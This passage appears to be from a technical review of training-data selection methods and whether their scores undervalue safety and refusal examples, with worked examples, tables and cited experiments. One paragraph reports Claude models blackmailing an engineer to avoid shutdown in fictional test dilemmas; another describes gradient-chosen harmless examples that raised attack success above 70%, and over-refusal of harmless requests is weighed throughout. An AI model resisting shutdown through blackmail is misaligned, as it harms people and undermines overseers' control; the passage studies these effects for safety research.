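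The same paper shows that a filter's usefulness can change with model size. The loss-based score IFD was far worse than random selection for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A filter based on neuron activations scored 0.3 points below random selection at the smaller size and 1.2 points above it at the larger one. Repeated searches at the smaller size varied by up to 0.6 points, so this reversal could be partly noise. With a small model, it may be easier to identify bad filters than to identify the best one.

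#### Keeping the mixture but rescoring the examples

A mixture of data types chosen for one model can work for another even when the values of individual examples don't transfer. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) describes a method that chooses both the mixture and the examples. Examples selected for a Qwen model gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model no advantage over a stratified sample. When the researchers kept the mixture chosen for Qwen but recalculated the examples' values with Llama, the method did better than the stratified sample in five paired runs (p = 0.007). The two models come from different families, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that a developer could use a proxy model to choose the mixture and the target model to choose examples within each type.

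The researchers also fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples chosen for an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored higher on three of four benchmarks, as one would expect with any reasonable data. They did not compare this selection with any other at 72 billion parameters, so the experiment shows only that the examples can be reused.

Even a proxy the same size as the original model can give misleading scores. *Data-DPO* (2026) scored image-and-text training data with a copy of the original model that had already trained on 5% of the data. It reports that this can shift the scores away from what the original model needs. LESS, however, worked much better after a warm-up on 5% of its data, so whether light training helps seems to depend on the method.

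### Preference and safety data

Selective DPO provides the most direct evidence for preference pairs. In its experiments, a smaller model's ranking worked almost as well as the larger model's own, but the best cut-off rose with model size. Using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's cut-off for the 14-billion-parameter one would have left out 17% of the pairs, even though those pairs were still useful on average. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the smaller model's ranking and testing several cut-offs on the larger model.

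Scores for safety data may depend more on the particular model. Zhang and colleagues found with DataRx that a model learns little from harmful requests it already refuses, and a small model and a large one are unlikely to answer exactly the same harmful requests. The small model might refuse every request for a phishing email but miss the danger in a request disguised as a chemistry exercise, while the large model recognises it. Scores from the small model would then favour examples that the large model doesn't need.

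Filtering out harmful influences may transfer better between model sizes. Reddy and colleagues' filter used gradients from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and still made an 8-billion-parameter model harder to attack. But they did not compare it with a filter based on the larger model's gradients, so it is unknown how much effectiveness, if any, is lost by using the smaller model.

Current leading models are almost certainly much larger than any of the models in these retraining tests. The largest model used to compare one data selection with another had 8 billion parameters, and the one test on a 72-billion-parameter model made no such comparison. The influence scores for the 35-billion-parameter model are for pretraining documents, not alignment data. So these experiments don't show whether a small model can pick the right preference pairs or safety examples for a leading model, or how many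 to keep.

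## Do the scores undervalue safety data?

Suppose one training example lowers a model's rate of harmful answers by 0.1 percentage points and another raises its mathematics score by 0.1 points. A method can estimate both effects accurately, but the developer decides which matters more by choosing the holdout set, the target examples or the performance measure. Safety examples can therefore get low scores because the method estimates their effects badly or because its target gives safety too little weight, and better estimates don't fix the second problem.

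Researchers have found biases against rare or difficult groups in image and tabular data. But no study seems to have compared the scores of safety examples with those of ordinary examples and then checked both by retraining. The case that scores undervalue safety data therefore rests on how the scores work and on indirect evidence.

### Dilution by ordinary examples

Suppose a holdout set of 1,000 examples contains 10 refusals of harmful requests. Training on a refusal to write a phishing email would lower the loss on each of those 10 by 1.0 and leave the other 990 unchanged, so the average holdout loss would fall by 0.01. Training on a neatly formatted recipe would lower the loss on each of the other 990 by only 0.02, but the average would fall by 0.0198, so the recipe would score about twice as high. If refusals made up a tenth of the holdout set, the refusal would lower the average by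 0.10 and the recipe by 0.018.

Influence scores have this problem whenever their target is the average holdout loss. RHO-LOSS is less vulnerable because it compares two losses on the candidate itself instead of averaging over the holdout set. If 10 refusals in the holdout set are enough to teach a model to refuse, the phishing example gets a high score no matter how many recipes the set also contains. The number of related holdout examples then matters more than their share of the set.

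In practice, safety data's share of the examples also matters. The holdout model is an ordinary network, which tends to learn common patterns first. The developer keeps the version with the lowest average validation loss, and 1% of the examples barely affect that average. Bankes and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by reducing one class of CIFAR-10 images from 10% of the data to 2.5% and then 1%. Accuracy on the worst class dropped less with their class-by-class method than with RHO-LOSS. At 1%, the median gap between the methods was 14% for one of the two classes they tried. Random selection also did worse as the class became rarer, so the scores caused only part of the drop.

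Scoring each example against its own training batch could remove rare safety examples altogether. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the dot product of each example's gradient with the batch's average gradient, and drop examples whose dot product is negative. They assume that most gradients in a batch point in a useful direction. In a hypothetical batch, 31 examples of helpful compliance have the gradient (1, 0) and one refusal has the gradient (−1, 2). The average is (0.94, 0.06), so the refusal scores −0.81 and the method drops it.

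In a batch of four, the same refusal would move the average to (0.5, 0.5), score 0.5 and be kept. Jia and colleagues call this self-protection, and they also offer a version that leaves each example out of the average it is compared with. In that version, the refusal would score −1 in either batch. Their method improved results with several training algorithms, including DPO. The risk to safety data depends on how often refusals oppose the rest of a batch in practice.

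### Rare examples that look unlearnable

The beekeeper's question, with its correct but unusual answer, had a RHO-LOSS score of only 0.3 because the holdout set contained little like it. Adding a few dozen similar questions to the holdout set could have raised the score to 1.9 without changing the question or the model in training, so the low score is an estimation error. The rare classes in the CIFAR-100 experiment scored too low for the same reason.

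Similar gaps occur in real safety data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the training meant to make Anthropic's Claude 4 models harmless was chat, with almost no cases in which the model could use tools. A holdout set drawn from the same data would probably have made an example about an agent's behaviour look hard to learn.

A developer who knows about a gap can fill it with a few dozen examples. A holdout model that starts from a broadly pretrained model may also need fewer examples, since it can draw on related knowledge. Neither remedy helps with a type of failure nobody has thought of.

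### Measured bias against groups

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several scores for pruning image datasets and measured accuracy on each class as well as the average. One score, Dynamic Uncertainty, measures how much the model's probability for an image's correct label varies during training. With one network on CIFAR-100, it was arguably the best method by average accuracy but among the worst for the weakest classes. When it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely.

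CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in every class, so the classes it removed were difficult, not rare. Most of the other scores, including an image's error early in training and the number of times the network forgot it, removed more images from the easy classes. Yet training on the images they kept rarely made the weakest class much more accurate than training on all the data did. Keeping more examples from a weak group doesn't help much if they are the wrong examples.

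Data values can also be lower for a rare class. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) studied nine tabular datasets. In one, the task was to predict whether a climate simulation would crash, and 91.3% of the simulations had succeeded. Two approximations of Data Shapley gave the crashes lower values than the successes. This can happen because performance is measured by accuracy. A classifier that always predicts success is already 91.3% accurate, so learning about crashes can add at most 8.7 percentage points.

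The bias depends on the method. A Shapley variant that separates an example's effect on its own class from its effect on other classes gave the two classes similar values. With leave-one-out values, removing the highest-valued examples made the classes less balanced, which suggests that crashes were over-represented among those examples. In most of the datasets, however, removing the lowest-valued 20% of examples worsened the balance. A developer who cleaned a dataset this way could remove much of the rare class without noticing.

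Naggita and LaChance also found that the values depend on routine choices made before scoring. On one dataset, two ways of handling missing entries produced rankings that correlated at only 0.32. They propose that anyone publishing data values attach a data-value card, a short document describing the intended use, the design choices and the known effects on different groups. For safety data, the card could list how many examples of each type of harm remain after filtering.

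### Averaging over tokens

A long refusal can have a low average loss, and so look almost learned, even when the model would almost never start it. For example, if the first five tokens of a 100-token refusal have a loss of 3 each and the other 95 have a loss of 0.1, the average is (15 + 9.5)/100 = 0.245. But the probability that the model writes those first five tokens is $e^{-15}$, about 1 in 3 million. The other 95 tokens are easy to predict only because the model is given the beginning of the refusal when their loss is calculated.

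If the holdout model's loss on each of the first five tokens is 0.5, the average falls to 0.12 and the RHO-LOSS score is 0.125. An ordinary answer of the same length, whose loss falls from 0.6 to 0.3 on every token, scores 0.30. Yet the probability of the refusal's opening rises from 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 12, which could turn a harmful answer into a safe one.

The first few tokens seem to matter more in safety training than elsewhere. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* that earlier studies often attribute the loss of safety after fine-tuning to shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. In experiments with TOSS, the token-level filter, fine-tuning weakened safety most at the first few tokens, which supports this explanation.

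Averaging doesn't lower the score of every refusal, though. If the refusal had only 10 tokens, its average loss would be (15 + 0.5)/10 = 1.55, and it would look very useful. The bias therefore favours short stock refusals over long ones that include an explanation. That could matter, because Kim and Kim found that a model trained only on the explanations answered far more harmless requests than one trained on full refusals.

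Scoring each token separately avoids the problem. DPO avoids it too, because its margin adds up log-probabilities instead of averaging them. The improvement in the first five tokens would count as a gain of 12.5 in log-probability, however long the rest of the response is.

### Failures too rare to sample

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a checker grades each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. Many algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. If all the answers succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

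Several methods therefore choose prompts by the model's success rate, $p$. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the model succeeds half the time. The paper proves that, for several common algorithms and under some assumptions about the gradients, the expected improvement from one training step has an upper limit proportional to $p(1-p)$. GRPO, another common algorithm, removes this dependence by dividing by the spread of the rewards, but it still learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward.

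Foster and colleagues estimate $p$ from eight answers to each question. On mathematics problems, their method needed 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps to match the best accuracy of ordinary training, and its final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar argument for keeping prompts of medium difficulty.

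*ThinkPrior* (2026) works out how often a group of $G$ answers includes both a success and a failure:

$$U(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The table applies both formulas with eight answers per prompt.

| Share of answers that fail | $p(1-p)$ | Chance of at least one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99.2% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 33.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |

A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong once in 1,000 attempts hardly needs more practice on it. But if the model gives out working instructions for a weapon at the same rate, and a million people ask, about 1,000 of them will get the instructions. Multiplying each prompt's score by the seriousness of the failure would rarely correct for this. A weight of 1,000 would raise the exact value of $p(1-p)$ from 0.001 to 1.0, above that of any ordinary prompt, but the score is estimated from only eight answers. All eight would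 be safe 99.2% of the time, and both the estimate and the weighted score would then be zero.

Failures of this kind seem to be common. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in five attempts at 4,923 of them. When they sampled 150 new answers to each of those prompts, 790 of the prompts (16%) had at least one unsafe answer. The overall share of unsafe answers was almost the same in both rounds, 7.50% and 7.54%, so these failures could not be detected from the average.

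Some of the 790 may not be real failures. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that received only safe answers would appear to fail at least once in 150 attempts. But a second model, Gemma 3n, had hidden failures on only 3.8% of the prompts it had passed, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged safe answers that often for Gemma.

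The failures were also partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the first five answers and the wording of the prompts. Among the apparently safe prompts, the 10% it rated riskiest accounted for 25% of Qwen's hidden failures. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. A developer could use either method to decide which prompts to sample hundreds of times instead of eight.

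The low score is partly justified, because reinforcement learning can't correct a failure that never appears in its samples. But once a developer has found such a failure, they can put the bad answer in a preference pair with a safe one, and the model can learn from the pair without producing the bad answer again.

### A target that is too narrow

A developer who wants to fix a particular failure may use examples of that failure as the target. Suppose one training example lowers the loss by 0.30 on this target but by only 0.02 in other situations that call for the same judgement. Another lowers it by 0.20 on the target and by 0.15 in those other situations. The first example scores higher on this narrow target, but if both kinds of situation counted equally, the second would score higher, at 0.175 compared with 0.16.

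Kutasov and colleagues faced this choice after Claude models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. They then improved the responses by telling the model that wrote them to think about its ethical obligations, and removed that instruction before training. Finally, they tried a different kind of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

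| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice matched the largest set of dilemmas with 28 times fewer tokens and produced the best overall result on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

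Kutasov and colleagues did not calculate influence or loss-difference scores, so the experiment doesn't show how those scores would have ranked the data. A method that selects examples resembling the target would probably have favoured the near-copies. Retraining, by contrast, showed the value of the advice even on the narrow test. But the advice and the largest set of dilemmas both reduced misaligned behaviour to about 1% on that test, so only the broader test distinguished them.

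They did try one quality score, from the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. Choosing the dilemma responses with it gave a worse result than using a language-model judge that simply checked whether the assistant had behaved well. They believe that the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in five public reward models. They rewrote the answers in medical, coding and science datasets as itemised lists, without changing the meaning, and fine-tuned three chat models on each version. The new format made the models safer in 17 of 18 comparisons. With the science data, it cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 from 57% to 32%. Yet the reward models often gave the reformatted answers lower scores, because they judge the quality of an answer and don't measure how training on it changes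 a model.

### Reasons to doubt that safety data scores too low

Small amounts of safety data can have large effects. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 2,000 examples, of which only 200 concerned safety. Afterwards, Llama 2 70B complied with none of the harmful requests in XSTest and 1% of those in another test. The paper reports no comparison model trained without the 200 safety examples, but it cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues that found a large benefit from small safety sets. Yin and colleagues likewise prevented most harmful answers with 700 examples.

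Some scores can find small sets of examples with large effects. Reddy and colleagues report that He and colleagues used gradients in 2024 to pick 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones and differed from safe ones. Fine-tuning on them raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Gradients can evidently identify examples that strongly affect safety if the target measures safety.

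A large effect from a small set also means that further examples add little. Suppose the first 200 safety examples cut harmful answers from 50% to 2%, and the next 200 cut them to 1.9%. Each example in the first group reduces harmful answers by an average of 0.24 percentage points, and each in the second by 0.0005. So a low score for the 201st example is correct. The low score becomes dangerous only if the developer uses it to discard all 400 examples at once. Shapley values have the same problem with large clusters of similar examples.

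Safety examples might even score too high, because the current loss on rare groups stays high for longer, as Mindermann and colleagues warned. RHO-LOSS beat random selection on the version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the holdout model has learned the rare group.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, studied how selecting data for reasons other than safety affects a model's safety. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on selections containing 10% of the tokens in a pool of about 300,000 instructions, which included coding, factual questions and refusals. One method chose examples with a high current loss, one used a quality score, and one aimed for a diverse set. A fourth combined a quality or loss score with a penalty for departing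 from the pool's original mixture of styles and refusals.

The table gives averages over three runs. The second column divides the share of responses containing refusal language by the share in the original data, so 1.25 means a 25% larger share.

| Selection method | Refusal language, relative to all data | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
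| Random | about 1 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 67.9 |
| High loss | 1.25 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 70.8 |
| Quality | 1.47 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 71.6 |
| Diversity | 1.03 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 69.4 |
| Matched mixture | 1.05 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 71.4 |

Selecting examples by high loss or by quality did not leave out refusals. But the model trained on the high-loss examples refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, even though it was trained on more refusals. Selection by loss may have picked unusual or mistaken refusals, which tend to have a high loss. It also picked 31% more responses that agreed with the user's assumptions, which could have made the model more compliant. Counting the safety examples a filter keeps is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

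The size of these effects is uncertain. One sentence in the paper's appendix says that selection by loss strengthens the refusal of harmful requests, which contradicts the main results. The paper's overall measure of behavioural change also looks inconsistent. It is supposed to express each change in units of the variation between random runs, and its value for selection by loss is 0.42. If the changes are weighted equally, that value taken literally would put every change in behaviour well within random variation. The paper reports the variation between runs for the task score but not for refusals, so readers can't resolve this. The results also come from selecting by high loss alone, and a loss-difference score, which adds a holdout model, could pick different refusals.

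A direct test would need retraining as well as scores. A developer could take a dataset with labelled sources, such as Olmo 3's, and proceed as follows:

1. Select safety and ordinary examples with similar response lengths and current losses.
2. Calculate RHO-LOSS and influence scores several times, using holdout sets in which 1%, 5% and 20% of the examples concern safety.
3. Form groups of 500 safety examples and groups of 500 ordinary ones with equal average scores.
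4. Retrain with and without each group, using several random seeds.
5. Measure the holdout loss, the answers to harmful requests, the refusals of harmless look-alikes and the performance on ordinary tasks.

If the safety groups lowered the holdout loss more than ordinary groups with the same score, the method would be underestimating the safety groups. If both lowered it equally but only the safety groups made the model safer, the estimates would be sound, and the developer would need a target other than holdout loss. Ten groups of each kind with three seeds would take 60 training runs, plus a few on the full dataset, which is feasible for a small model.

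### Corrections and their cost in needless refusals

The simplest correction for dilution is to give safety examples more weight in the holdout set. Bankes and colleagues do something similar for each class when they train their holdout models, multiplying the weight of its examples by ten for images and five for text. SEAL goes further and uses only safe examples as its target, but it showed little benefit in the independent test.

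Shapley values make it easy to change the weights afterwards. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, first calculate $\Phi_{i,j}$, the average contribution of training example $i$ to a correct prediction on test example $j$. The value of example $i$ for a group $G$ of test examples is then

$$\phi_i(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}\Phi_{i,j}$$

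They combine these group values to measure how much each training example reduces the accuracy gap between groups such as men and women, and give helpful examples more weight in training. The test examples can come from a small, fair dataset even if the training data is large and biased. The calculation is exact only for a simple classifier that labels each case by its most similar training examples. They report fairer models with similar accuracy, but chatbots pose a much harder problem.

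The same arithmetic shows how a safety-weighted target can go wrong. Suppose a stock refusal contributes +0.40 to correct behaviour on harmful requests and −0.30 on harmless requests that look similar, while a refusal with a careful explanation contributes +0.35 and −0.05. Neither affects ordinary requests.

| Weights for harmful, look-alike and ordinary requests | Stock refusal | Explained refusal |
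|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.200 | 0.175 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.025 | 0.075 |

Raising the weight on harmful requests alone makes both examples look valuable, but it ranks the stock refusal above the explained one. Raising the weight on the look-alikes as well puts the explained refusal first again.

#### Quotas

A quota guarantees each category a share of the training data, whatever its examples score. In DRoP, Vysogorets and colleagues train a model on all the data and measure its error on each class. They then keep more examples from the classes with higher error, choosing at random within each class.

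Their theory explains why removing examples can help the worst class but raise the average error. Two classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, and the second is twice as wide, so more of it overlaps with the first and it is harder to classify. With equal numbers of examples, the best cut-off between them gives error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%. Halving the number of examples from the easier class moves the cut-off, and both error rates become 9.1%. The worst class's error falls by 3 points, while the average error rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

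Choosing at random within each class matters because a score that removes the most typical examples may leave the two classes in the right proportions but change the distribution of examples within each, so the cut-off stays close to where it started. This is also why scores that remove more of the easy class often don't help the hard one.

For safety data, the categories could be types of harm. In the DataRx paper, Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that improved safety selection by sampling across harmful topics, which fits their own results with balanced refusals. But topic quotas don't control every property of the selected data. When Zeng and colleagues balanced only the topics of a quality-based selection, most of the increase in answer length remained. Their matched mixture also keeps the original data's share of refusals, so it can't correct a dataset with too few.

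#### Protecting the worst group

A developer can give more weight to the groups on which the model does worse, as Bankes and colleagues do, instead of fixing the weights in advance. A simplified version of their rule multiplies each group's weight by $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the group's holdout loss, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 for ordinary requests, 1.0 for look-alikes and 2.0 for harmful requests, their weights after one update are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. The real method changes the weights much more gradually.

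The developer doesn't need a separate group for every kind of request. On CIFAR-100, Bankes and colleagues protected 20 broad groups instead of 100 classes and still reached 26% accuracy on the worst class, compared with 16% for RHO-LOSS. But the groups must separate the behaviours that matter. If harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes share a group, a model can lower the group's loss by refusing most of both.

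#### When more refusals do harm

The experiment by Zeng and colleagues illustrates the trade-off. Compared with random selection, quality-based selection raised the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points for harmful requests and 4.8 for harmless ones. A service that receives 1,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless look-alikes a day would then refuse 39 more of the harmful requests and 240 more of the harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous answers to those 39 requests would be, so a single weight for all safety data is too crude.

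Better training responses can make a model refuse fewer harmless requests without changing which prompts the developer selects. Si and colleagues trained each model in three ways on the same 200 safety prompts. One version learned plain refusals. The other two learned to reflect briefly on the request before refusing. The model itself wrote the reflections for one of these versions, and GPT-4 wrote them for the other. With plain refusals, Llama 2 70B answered 64% of the XSTest prompts that are harmless but resemble harmful ones. With GPT-4's reflections, it answered 96% and was no more likely to comply with harmful requests.
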